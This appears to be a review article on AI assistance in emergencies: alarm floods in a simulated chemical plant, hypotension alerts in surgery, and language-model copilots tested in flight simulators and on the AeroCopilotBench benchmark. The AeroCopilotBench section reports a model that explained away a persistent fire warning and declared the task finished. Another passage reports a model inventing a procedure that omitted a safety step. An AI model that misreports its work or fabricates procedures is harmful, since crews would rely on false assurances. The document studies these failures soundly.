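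Deciding first may also take no extra time when the assistant is slow. The harbour model that Christensen and colleagues tested took about 30 seconds to respond, and an operator could use that time to form a view. The operator should not just wait, because the model's answer would then anchor their judgement.

Withholding the advice does not help when the operator and the assistant make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI support in pathology, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where inaccurate AI output reinforces a person's wrong opinion. A hurried operator is especially unlikely to question an answer when two apparently independent judgements support it.

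People may also keep hurrying after an emergency ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with the timers, they tended to keep up the faster pace without them. Similarly, an operator who rushes through one alarm could also rush through the next, even with plenty of time.

### When there are minutes to think

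Whether it is better to use AI early or late in a task can reverse when people have more time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

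People given 10 minutes scored 3.80 if they had the chatbot for the first third of the time, 3.49 if they had it throughout, and 2.75 if they never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began by working alone tended to write better essays. People who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

For a plant operator with half an hour, that loss of memory could matter more than the essay scores, because the operator may need those details when the situation changes. The scores mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents, not whether the decision was right. The experiment supports consulting an assistant early when there is too little time to read everything, and reading first when there is enough. It doesn't show how much time an operator in a control room would need for reading first to be the better choice.

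### Advice during continuous control

A pilot keeping an aircraft level cannot give a first answer, consider advice and then give a second, because each movement of the controls changes the situation and the next has to follow almost at once. The pilot's first judgment may also rest on a misleading bodily sensation, as in spatial disorientation, when pilots misjudge their position or motion. Mannan's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks*, cites an FAA report that attributed 367 fatal general aviation accidents between 2003 and 2021 to spatial disorientation.

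Mannan asked 20 adults to balance a simulated pendulum with a joystick. The pendulum crashed if it reached 60 degrees from upright. Participants saw it only as a field of moving dots, which made it hard to keep track of the upright position. An AI assistant displayed an arrow showing which way to push. The arrow appeared when the pendulum was more than 15 degrees from upright, or more than 12 if another model estimated the chance of a crash at 80% or higher.

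This left very little time. Mannan had also built simulated pilots that imitated people of different skill, and the most skilled let the pendulum move at an average of about 53 degrees a second. At that speed, the pendulum would go from 15 degrees to 60 in 0.85 seconds. The 0.4-second reaction time Mannan used for the simulated pilots would take up almost half of that.

People followed the arrows only about 44% of the time. Mannan counted an arrow as followed if the person pushed in its direction within 0.45 seconds, so the figure includes pushes people would have made anyway and excludes slower responses. Mannan had assumed a much higher rate, 80%, when using the simulated pilots to select assistants for the experiment. A designer who assumes that people will obey a prompt can greatly overestimate how much it will help.

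The assistants people followed also differed from the ones they said they trusted. The assistant they followed most, at 53%, had learned only from the pendulum's physics, and it tended to make the pendulum swing faster. When the roles were reversed and people corrected the assistants, they disagreed with this one most. Mannan then retrained the assistants on such corrections. Although 70% of participants preferred the retrained version and 15% the original, they followed the retrained assistants slightly less often.

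Only four people used each type of assistant at a time, so the comparisons between types are weak. But across Mannan's experiments, which included navigation in a flight simulator, people trusted intuitive, unobtrusive help even when it did not improve their performance. Asking operators whether they trust an assistant is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them in an emergency.

Mannan did not vary how much time people had, so the pendulum results show what people do with advice when they have less than a second, but not whether they would use it better with three seconds.

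### Would trained operators behave the same way?

All the experiments that varied time pressure and have known participant numbers used lay people or novices. Most of the tasks were single judgements about a fixed image or set of facts, and mistakes had no serious consequences. The puzzles in Swaroop and colleagues' study put all the relevant information on the screen, whereas a pilot or an anaesthetist relies heavily on knowledge from training.

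The effect of a starting point will probably carry over to trained operators, since Rastogi and colleagues point to earlier research in which experts also took mental shortcuts when making critical decisions, but its size may be quite different. Trained operators often recognise a familiar problem quickly, so they might form a first view in much less than 14 seconds and have more reason to be confident in it. In the face-matching experiment, confident answers were the hardest to change, which suggests that experts facing a familiar problem will be more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. In an unfamiliar situation, such as ice on the tailplane, even an experienced pilot may respond more like the people who were guessing.

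Results from still images are harder to apply to a situation that keeps changing. The faces in Hua and colleagues' experiment vanished, so participants could not gain new evidence by taking longer after the advice. At the solvent plant, an operator who waits another minute might see that the pressure is still falling or get a reply from the technician. Waiting can therefore settle a disagreement that thought alone could not, but the vapour gets closer to the heater in the meantime. The operator's first view and the assistant's advice also go out of date, so a hurried operator who anchors on either may be acting on a situation that has already changed.

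## Does performance improve when AI ranks the warnings and selects the procedure?

A single fault in a chemical plant, such as a stuck valve, can set off dozens of alarms because it changes the pressure, level and temperature in everything connected to it. The operator has to find the alarm that matters, work out its cause and look up the right procedure in the time available. An AI assistant can rank the alarms, or it can diagnose the fault and select the procedure itself.

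### Alarm floods

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them. Under ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems, a flood starts when one operator receives more than 10 new alarms in 10 minutes, and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. EEMUA's guidance treats fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after an upset as manageable, and more than 100 as definitely excessive.

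Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant for hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. It also found that the plant had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. Nobody can read an alarm, judge it and look up a procedure in 2.4 seconds, so the operators could not use most of the information in the alarms, even though much of it was true.

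### The formaldehyde plant experiment

A group of researchers based mainly in Turin and Dublin tested several remedies on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. The plant had 80 alarms, including some that were irrelevant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few more experienced engineers, and each had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

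| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Engineers, not the AI, ranked the alarms beforehand and marked the priorities in yellow, orange and red. The AI's job was to find the fault and select the steps. The experiment therefore tests the ranking by comparing group 2 with group 1, and the AI by comparing group 4 with group 3.

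Everyone worked through the same three scenarios in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down a pump in the meantime to keep the pressure from falling too far.

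The third scenario was much harder. A cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and nobody could repair it from the control room. The operator had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to the equipment, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes were up.

### How the AI finds the fault and selects the steps

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built the AI around an influence diagram. This is a Bayesian network, like the ones in Vista, that also includes the decisions open to the operator and the utilities of the possible outcomes. Their diagram was *dynamic*, meaning that it repeated the network over time, with one copy for each of the next ten minutes. This let the AI predict how the pressure would change under each possible action.

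The AI detects a fault by looking for readings that do not fit together. For readings e₁, e₂ and so on, it calculates:

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …)]

The numerator is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they would occur together according to the model of the plant. A positive result means that the combination is less likely under the model than it would be if the readings were unrelated.

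In an invented example, the nitrogen control is on automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so in the model they coincide only 1% of the time. When they do, the conflict is ln(0.09 ÷ 0.01), or about 2.2, and the AI reports an anomaly.

The AI then tests possible faults to see which one removes the conflict. Suppose a failed control valve has a probability of 1%, and the model gives a probability of 0.8% for all three together (automatic control, low flow and failed valve). The conflict becomes log(0.0009 ÷ 0.008), or about −2.2. The failed valve explains the readings, so the AI names it as the fault.

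To select the steps, the AI compares the expected utility of each possible setting, much as Horvitz and Barry's formulas do. The utilities are financial losses, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. The AI leaves out any step where the normal setting is still best, which makes its procedure much shorter than the written version. It also updates the steps as readings change. In the second scenario, it first identifies the control valve as the fault. When the flow is still low ten seconds after the operator tries the remedy, it identifies the supply instead and recommends the backup.

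An influence diagram of this kind works with ranges, so it can recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour but not an exact figure. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, supplies the exact figure, for example 5.6. The operator sees this figure only if it falls inside the recommended range, and otherwise sees the range. This check limits the damage that the less transparent second model can do, but it would be hard to apply to an assistant that generates its procedures with a language model.

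The AI had much less information about the third scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered it infeasible to model the whole process within their project, so they built a small model for this fault. It could suggest temperatures for the cooling water and advise the operator to call the supervisor.

### Faster action in the easier scenarios

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the two groups with on-screen procedures, one with the AI and one without. Average times were:

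| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First control action, scenario 1 | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| First control action, scenario 2 | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| First control action, scenario 3 | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |
| "Response time", scenario 1 | 339 seconds | 259 seconds |
| "Response time", scenario 2 | 361 seconds | 155 seconds |
| "Response time", scenario 3 | 788 seconds | 680 seconds |

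People using the AI took their first action almost three minutes sooner in the first scenario and more than three minutes sooner in the second. Both differences are statistically significant, as is the difference in response time in the second scenario. Part of the gain came because the AI could report a fault before any alarm sounded. An earlier alarm without advice might have saved some of the same time.

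The last row is easy to misread because "response time" may mean something different there. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which analysed all four groups, defines response time in the first two scenarios as how long the operator took to make the right adjustment, so a lower figure is better. In the third, it is how long the operator kept the cooling system under control, so a higher figure is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, as the size of their figures suggests, people with the AI lost control almost two minutes sooner. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it isn't evidence that the AI helped.

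Acting sooner also made little difference to whether people succeeded in the easier scenarios. Nearly everyone succeeded in the first scenario with or without the AI, and error rates in the second did not differ significantly. But people using the AI had less serious consequences for the tank in the second scenario and set off fewer alarms in both.

The researchers' measure of "overall performance" also favoured the AI in these two scenarios, but it is mostly another measure of speed. It labels the fastest quarter of participants "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor", so about half would count as poor even if every participant saved the plant.

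### Ranking, paper and AI in an alarm flood

In the alarm flood, colouring the alarms by priority helped more clearly than the AI did. Group 2 made fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). The difference in errors would be weak evidence alone, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on these two groups and one or two would probably reach that level by chance. The difference in control time is stronger evidence. Ranking made little difference in the two scenarios without a flood, as one would expect with few alarms to rank.

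Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the data from all four groups. The models disagree about which group did best in the flood:

| Estimated chance of success, scenario 3 | Bayesian network | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unranked alarms, paper | 22% | 31% |
| 2: ranked alarms, paper | 52% | 38% |
| 3: ranked alarms, on screen | 36% | 43% |
| 4: ranked alarms, on screen, AI | 31% | 45% |

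The regression appears to treat the four groups as steps on a single scale and to assume that each step has the same effect in every scenario. It can therefore hardly show whether a tool helps with easy faults but hinders with hard ones. The Bayesian network can let the group's effect vary by scenario, so its estimates for the flood are probably more reliable.

However, with 21 to 23 people in each group, error rates did not differ significantly between paper and on-screen procedures (p = 0.56), or between on-screen procedures with and without the AI (p = 0.18), so the results do not show that paper is better than AI. Amazu and colleagues conclude that familiar, simple paper may have advantages in complex situations. The safer conclusion is that the AI's clear speed advantage disappeared when the situation became difficult.

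The experiment cannot show why. The third scenario was the only one with a flood, but it was also the only one with a fault the operator could not repair and the only one for which the AI had such a limited model. It also always came last, when people may have been tired.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) suggests some reasons, based on notes the researchers made during the sessions. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, but the AI's shorter version seemed to conflict with the full one, and people who saw a conflict tended to stop using the AI. During the alarm flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor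 alarm alone, but none of them managed to.

Some participants turned to the AI mainly when they realised they had no time to work through the full procedure. The researchers therefore recommend hiding the suggestions until the operator asks for them. That might encourage operators to think for themselves, but it would also lose some of the three minutes that early suggestions saved. A compromise would be to announce the fault at once and provide the steps on request.

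### Did the AI's users understand less?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness, and the ratings were about the same with and without the AI. During each scenario, a researcher asked them what was happening, why, and what would change next, and scored their answers from 1 to 5. Participants with the AI scored significantly lower overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the AI, whereas those who worked through the full procedure learned more about the situation.

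That is plausible, and it fits the finding by Mosier and colleagues that pilots who work through a checklist by hand understand the situation better. But the two groups answered different questions. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm to check first and why it had sounded. Those with the AI had to say what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. Many participants answered the first question around the sixth minute, but those with the AI could get it as early as the second, when they had seen much less of the fault develop. The researchers who scored the answers could also see which group each participant was in.

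Later papers have made the result look less certain than it was. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract that the AI increased situation awareness, but its results show lower scores with the AI on both measures. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), repeats the claim in its abstract but warns in its introduction that awareness may fall. All these papers use the same sessions, so the evidence still comes from a single experiment. Awareness probably fell in that experiment, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

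Abbas and colleagues also found that, within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely had higher awareness scores. The questions were about the suggestions, so people who had paid the most attention to them would naturally score best. The finding therefore may not contradict the idea that relying on the AI reduces understanding.

A fairer test would ask both groups the same questions about the plant at the same point in the fault's development, and have the answers scored by someone who does not know which group gave them. It could also remove the AI halfway through and see which operators can continue without it, since being able to do so is an operator's most important reason to understand the situation.

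### Workload and stress

The AI was also supposed to reduce workload. On a standard questionnaire, participants with the AI reported less frustration but about the same mental demand, time pressure and effort. The overall workload score did not differ. In the first analysis, their heart rates were slightly lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the measurements from 41 of the participants, allowing for differences between people before the task. The difference in pulse was then no longer significant (p = 0.15), and skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly either. The only clear difference was that people with the AI had pupils 5% to 9% smaller while a critical alarm was active.

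Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load. But pupils also respond to the brightness of what a person is looking at, and eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked at different parts of the screen. A lower load isn't always an advantage, because someone who has stopped trying to work out what has gone wrong would also show less effort.

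### Warnings of low blood pressure during surgery

In the plant, the AI's warning came with steps to follow, but researchers have also tested a warning in operating theatres that leaves more of the response to the clinician. Anaesthetic drugs and blood loss often lower a patient's blood pressure, and low pressure during surgery is associated with later damage to the kidneys and heart. Researchers in this field usually define hypotension, or low blood pressure, as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute.

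The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, uses machine learning to estimate the risk of hypotension in the next few minutes, based on the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. The index runs from 0 to 100, and the monitor usually gives an alert at 85. *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis* (Hatib et al., 2018) reported that the index detected 92% of episodes five minutes ahead and correctly classified 92% of the periods without one. Fifteen minutes ahead, the figures were 88% and 87%.

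Two randomised trials published in 2020 tested whether the alerts reduced hypotension and came to opposite conclusions. Wijnberge and colleagues ran the HYPE trial in Amsterdam, and Maheshwari and colleagues ran the other in the United States. Both measured hypotension as a time-weighted average, which multiplies how far the pressure falls below 65 mmHg by how long it stays there, then divides by the length of the operation. A patient who spends 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation at 55 mmHg scores 10 × 10 ÷ 200, or 0.5 mmHg.

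| | HYPE | Maheshwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 analysed | 214 enrolled |
| Median hypotension with the alerts | 0.10 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Median hypotension without the alerts | 0.44 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |

In HYPE, patients typically spent 8 minutes with low blood pressure (hypotension) if the anaesthetist had the alerts, and 33 minutes if not. The other trial found no difference, but its patients had very little hypotension even without the alerts. They had not much more than HYPE's patients had with the alerts, so there was much less to prevent.

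Clinicians in the second trial also left about half of the alerts untreated. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that the alerts came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated or clinicians ignored the alerts. When they looked only at episodes in which clinicians intervened, patients with alerts had less hypotension. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on and may have chosen the patients who were easiest to treat.

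Reducing hypotension matters mainly if patients are healthier afterwards. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested this with 917 patients in Spain. After surgery, 6.1% of patients treated with the index and 7.0% of the others developed moderate or severe kidney injury, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only about 60 cases, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it rules out a very large one.

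### Does the index predict more than the blood pressure does?

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias*, argued that data selection had made the index look better than it was. The examples of approaching hypotension came from the minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at the time, while the examples of safety came only from periods when the pressure stayed above 75. A pressure of 70 could therefore appear only as a sign of approaching hypotension, even though many patients in real operations stay at 70 without getting worse. A model trained and tested on such data can score very well by learning little more than to predict hypotension whenever the pressure is below 75.

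Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied by testing the index as a clinician would use it, starting from its value and checking whether hypotension followed. They found that it predicted about as well as in the original study. This answers the objection that the index works only on selected data, but it does not show that the index adds predictive value beyond the blood pressure already on the monitor. Mulder and colleagues (2024) compared the index with blood pressure during surgery and found that a simple pressure alarm set in the low seventies predicted hypotension equally well.

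The alert then adds nothing for an anaesthetist who has just checked the pressure, but it may help one who is busy with something else and has not looked. The improvement in HYPE may therefore be real even if it came from the prompt and the treatment instructions rather than the prediction. A hospital could test this by giving one group of anaesthetists the index and another a simple pressure alarm, with the same instructions for both.

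### A warning needs a workable response

In both the plant and the operating theatre, the benefit depended heavily on what people could do after the warning. In the first two plant scenarios, the AI identified a fault that the operator could correct from the control room, gave the steps and usually suggested an exact setting. In the third, the AI had no clear benefit. It could only help the operator manage the fault until someone else repaired it.

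An alert about blood pressure is somewhere in between. The pressure may fall because the blood vessels have widened, because the patient has lost blood or because the heart is pumping weakly, and each cause needs a different treatment. Other measurements on the monitor help to distinguish the causes, but the anaesthetist has to interpret them and treat the patient within a few minutes. Giving fluid to a patient with a weak heart could make things worse, so the anaesthetist may sometimes be right to leave an alert untreated while looking for the cause.

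A rough calculation shows how much the response matters. The share of episodes that an alert prevents is:

share prevented = share warned of × share acted on × share of treatments that work in time

Suppose the alert precedes 90% of episodes, clinicians act on half of the alerts, and treatment works in 60% of cases. The alerts then prevent 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%, of episodes. A perfect predictor would raise this only to 30%. If clinicians acted on 90% of the alerts, the existing predictor would prevent about 49%. Designers would therefore gain more by helping clinicians choose a response faster, for example by naming the likely cause and one treatment for it. However, clinicians who act on nearly every alert also treat more patients because of false alarms, so this is worthwhile only if the alerts are usually right or unnecessary treatment does little harm.

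## How far can language models be trusted with emergency procedures?

The AI in the formaldehyde plant could select steps only for faults its builders had modelled, and they could not model the whole plant. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, avoids this limit. It can take in the handbook for almost any aircraft or plant and answer questions about it in ordinary language, but it can also write a convincing procedure that is wrong.

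An assistant can help with a procedure by finding the right page, adapting the steps to the situation or carrying them out. A pilot who gets a page headed "engine fire" during an electrical fire will probably notice the mistake at once, but a wrongly adapted step is harder to spot because it looks much like a correct one. If the assistant moves the switches itself, the pilot may learn of a mistake only from how the aircraft responds.

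### Finding the right page

Pilots can already search their manuals by keyword. *A question-answering system for aircraft pilots' documentation* (2020) reports that an early question-answering tool helped more than keyword search on complex questions, which required pilots to combine at least two parts of the manual.

Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, measured how often a newer tool finds the right page. They used the 961-page maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. The tool converts each page, including its diagrams, into sets of numbers that represent the content. It does the same with the question and returns the pages that match best. On 400 test questions, it did much better with text than with diagrams:

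| Subject of question | Right page came first | Right page was in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Warnings and cautions | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |

A language model then wrote an answer from the top five pages. The process took about 17 seconds on a modest processor, which is fast enough for a technician in a hangar but longer than the shortest collision warnings allow.

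Questions in an emergency would probably be harder than the test questions. Another language model wrote the test questions from the manual, and although experts checked them, some stay very close to the manual's wording. One asks for the figure that shows a "0.25-inch notch" in a door seal. A pilot in trouble is more likely to describe a symptom, such as a smell or a vibration.

In one failure, the tool was asked how to remove a radio antenna and returned a page with a drawing of the antenna, but not the page before it, which had the instructions. The language model invented a plausible procedure from the drawing and left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch. A technician looking at the page would have seen that it contained no steps.

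### How a retrieval assistant adapts its advice

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that finds relevant pages and also fits its advice to the flight. The researchers built it at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320neo. Like the Cessna tool, it uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program looks up relevant text and gives it to the language model with the question, so the model relies less on what it learned in training.

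Before the flight, LeRAAT cuts the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages and converts each into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the aircraft raises a warning or the pilot asks a question during the flight, LeRAAT collects the current flight readings and alert messages and finds the ten passages closest in meaning to the query. It adds the weather and runways at nearby airports and sends everything to a language model, GPT-4o, with an instruction to be brief. Once the advice appears, the pilot can ask follow-up questions, such as how long the fuel will last.

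The passages that most closely match a query can be the wrong ones, because a handbook's pages on engine failure just after take-off and at altitude share many words but call for different steps.

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two scenarios. In one, fuel became unbalanced between the wings on a flight from Miami to San Francisco, and LeRAAT suggested a possible leak and ranked airports for landing. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and LeRAAT advised landing because more systems would probably fail if the flight continued. All three pilots valued its comparison of airports but wanted to talk to it instead of typing. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster, though three pilots are far too few to show that the advice was the reason. Schlichting and colleagues did not measure how often LeRAAT's advice was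 right.

The pilots' preference makes sense. Airbus aircraft already display the actions for many faults they detect, as one did on Qantas Flight 32, so pilots don't need a language model to look those up. But they can't use a manual to look up which airport is best for a particular combination of fault, weather and remaining fuel.

### Trials in real aircraft

The same Stanford laboratory has since tested an assistant of this kind in flight. Hickman's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes a trial in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant on an iPad and once without it. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, the pilots were students at the school, and the researchers wanted to measure workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. In January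 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results, and they do not appear to have published any by early December. The order of the flights will matter when interpreting the results, as it did in Jei and colleagues' convoy experiment.

The European DARWIN project is testing an assistant that can also take over some of the flying. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, a report from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes four flights with four test pilots in Italy in May 2025. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the system gave alerts and took over tasks. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing. If a passenger was ill, it could suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control for the pilot.

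DLR's project web page, *DARWIN*, states that the four flights confirmed lower workload and better situation awareness, but gives no figures. Four flights can show that such a system works in the air, but are too few to show how often it would fail. DLR describes the system only as "AI-based", so the results may have little relevance to language models.

### When the manual was available and the advice was still wrong

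Arnold, Robertson and colleagues got more informative results from a simulator experiment, reported in *A Pilot Study*, in which 23 pilots flew a light aircraft, the Beech G36, out of a mountain airport in extreme heat. The scenarios recreated the conditions of real accidents. One group had a chatbot based on Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, which could retrieve text from the aircraft's manuals. The other had LISA, an assistant that compares the flight with past accidents and gives short alerts without being asked.

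In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power, and the pilot should have stayed on the ground. Everyone in the chatbot group took off and crashed, whereas about 80% of the LISA group avoided this. The chatbot mostly responded only when asked, and a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it.

In the second scenario, every pilot with LISA cleared the mountains, compared with 4 of the 11 pilots in the chatbot group. Nine of the 11 had given up on the chatbot by then. The other two asked it how to set the flaps, and both crashed after it told them to extend the flaps slightly. That is right for most training aircraft, but the G36's handbook calls for no flaps in those conditions.

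Five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot also crashed, so we can't conclude from the numbers alone that its advice caused the crashes. But the advice reduced the aircraft's performance and confirmed a mistaken belief that most of the pilots already held. The chatbot gave this wrong advice even though the right handbook was among the documents it could search.

The experiment is weaker evidence that LISA is the better design. LISA relied on accident reports, which suited the experiment's accident-based scenarios, and the two assistants differed in both what they told pilots and when. A language model that monitored the engine and gave short warnings might have done much better than the chatbot.

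### How AeroCopilotBench tests models at the controls

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can carry out emergency procedures themselves. They built simulated cockpits for the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. They wrote 73 tasks based on the two aircraft's handbooks, including restarting an engine, dealing with an electrical fire and lowering the landing gear by hand. The model acts as the crew member who monitors and operates the aircraft's systems, while an imaginary captain flies.

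In each run, the model receives a description of the situation. It can then list the controls, read an instrument, set a control or look up background information such as the weather. The model cannot see or directly change some facts about the aircraft, such as whether a fire is still burning. Each time the model sets a control, the program checks whether the settings so far meet the conditions for changing one of these facts. To put out an electrical fire, for example, the model has to cut every source of power on the handbook's list. The run ends when the model declares that it has finished or reaches 48 turns.

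The tasks include 259 safety constraints, also from the handbooks. Some forbid an action under certain conditions, such as opening the cabin vents before a fire is out. Others forbid an action at all times, such as letting the PA-44 fall below 56 knots, the lowest speed at which it is controllable on one engine. Others require an early action, such as setting the best gliding speed soon after an engine fails. The program carries out unsafe actions without flagging them to the model, and an unsafe action still counts if the model later corrects it.

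Each task has several goals for the state of the aircraft at the end, and some of these are critical. The scoring is:

goal score = 0 if any critical goal is unmet; otherwise, goals met ÷ all goals

success = a goal score of 1 and no safety violations

In a hypothetical task with ten goals, a model that restarts the engine but leaves one switch in the wrong position would get a goal score of 0.9, but the run would still count as a failure.

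### Which emergencies the models could handle

Twelve models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and the weakest in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks. If every run had the same independent 72.6% chance of success, that figure would be only about 38% (0.726³), so its failures cluster in particular tasks. They also cluster by emergency:

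| Emergency | Aircraft | Successful runs, GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Engine fire | Cessna 172S | 6 of 6 |
| Engine failure and shutdown in flight | Piper PA-44 | 35 of 36 |
| Electrical fire | Cessna 172S | 14 of 30 |
| Voltage too high or too low | Cessna 172S | 5 of 12 |
| Engine fire | Piper PA-44 | 1 of 12 |

Watching the model handle an engine fire in the Cessna would have given a pilot a very misleading idea of how it would perform in the Piper.

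Despite the clustering, three runs per task are too few for a designer to identify the emergencies a model handles every time and approve it only for those. A model that succeeds on a task 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time. The figures also imply that GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only one or two of its three runs on at least 21 of the 73 tasks.

Most failed runs left the procedure incomplete. Across all 12 models, 66.6% of the failed runs reached every critical goal but missed some other required end state. Another 32.2% missed a critical goal, and 1.2% met every goal but broke a safety constraint. GPT-5.6-sol violated a constraint in fewer than 3% of its runs, and its average goal score was 0.935.

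These results are less alarming than a 27% failure rate sounds, since a missed end state may be only a minor switch in the wrong position. But a nearly complete procedure can give a crew false confidence, and even a step done late can do harm, as in the St. Louis engine fire.

### Plausible in general, wrong for the aircraft

The PA-44 has cowl flaps, which let cooling air flow through the engine compartment. Its handbook requires the pilot to open the cowl flap on the side of an engine fire. Yuan and colleagues examined the failed runs of four models that showed their reasoning, and found that three often closed this flap to starve the fire of oxygen. A pilot without the handbook open might well have agreed with that reasoning. One of the three models, qwen3.7-max, gave this reason in all 11 of its failed runs on that emergency.

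In one run on an electrical fire in the Cessna, deepseek-v4-pro failed in a different way. It left the standby battery armed because it judged this to be normal, so the simulated fire never went out. The fire warning stayed on through five more checks. The model suggested that the light might stay on until a reset, opened the cabin vents, restored the power and reported that it had finished. In a real aircraft, the fire might have gone out anyway, or continued after a perfect procedure, but it is dangerous for a copilot to explain away a fire warning in either case.

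Of the four models' 557 failed runs, 54.4% contained a step that the model skipped or wrongly changed for no visible reason, although it had usually done that step correctly in another run. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. The stronger models made far fewer unexplained mistakes than the weaker ones, but about as many mistakes with stated reasons.

The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, shows the same weakness. It succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks from emergencies where several models shared a mistaken reason, but in 80% on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard. Better models may therefore still make many of these errors, because the reasons behind them are sensible for aircraft in general. The remedy is probably to consult the handbook for the specific aircraft.

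### What the models were not given

AeroCopilotBench gave the models no emergency procedures to read and no tool for finding them, and instructed them to recall the procedures from their own knowledge. The benchmark therefore measures memory and care in execution, and its 72.6% result does not estimate how well a retrieval assistant such as LeRAAT would do.

With the right handbook page, the models would probably stop closing the cowl flap. The page may not stop them from skipping steps that they perform in other runs, because they can evidently perform those steps without it. In 88% of the cases where GPT-5.6-sol left out a step, it performed that step in another run of the same task. To separate the two kinds of mistake, researchers could repeat the 73 tasks with the right page, with a similar but wrong page and with no page.

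The test also leaves out time pressure. The simulated aircraft changes only when the model sets a control, so delays don't affect it. GPT-5.6-sol took an average of 13 turns and 51 actions per task, including readings, and a real aircraft with a failed engine would lose height during each of them.

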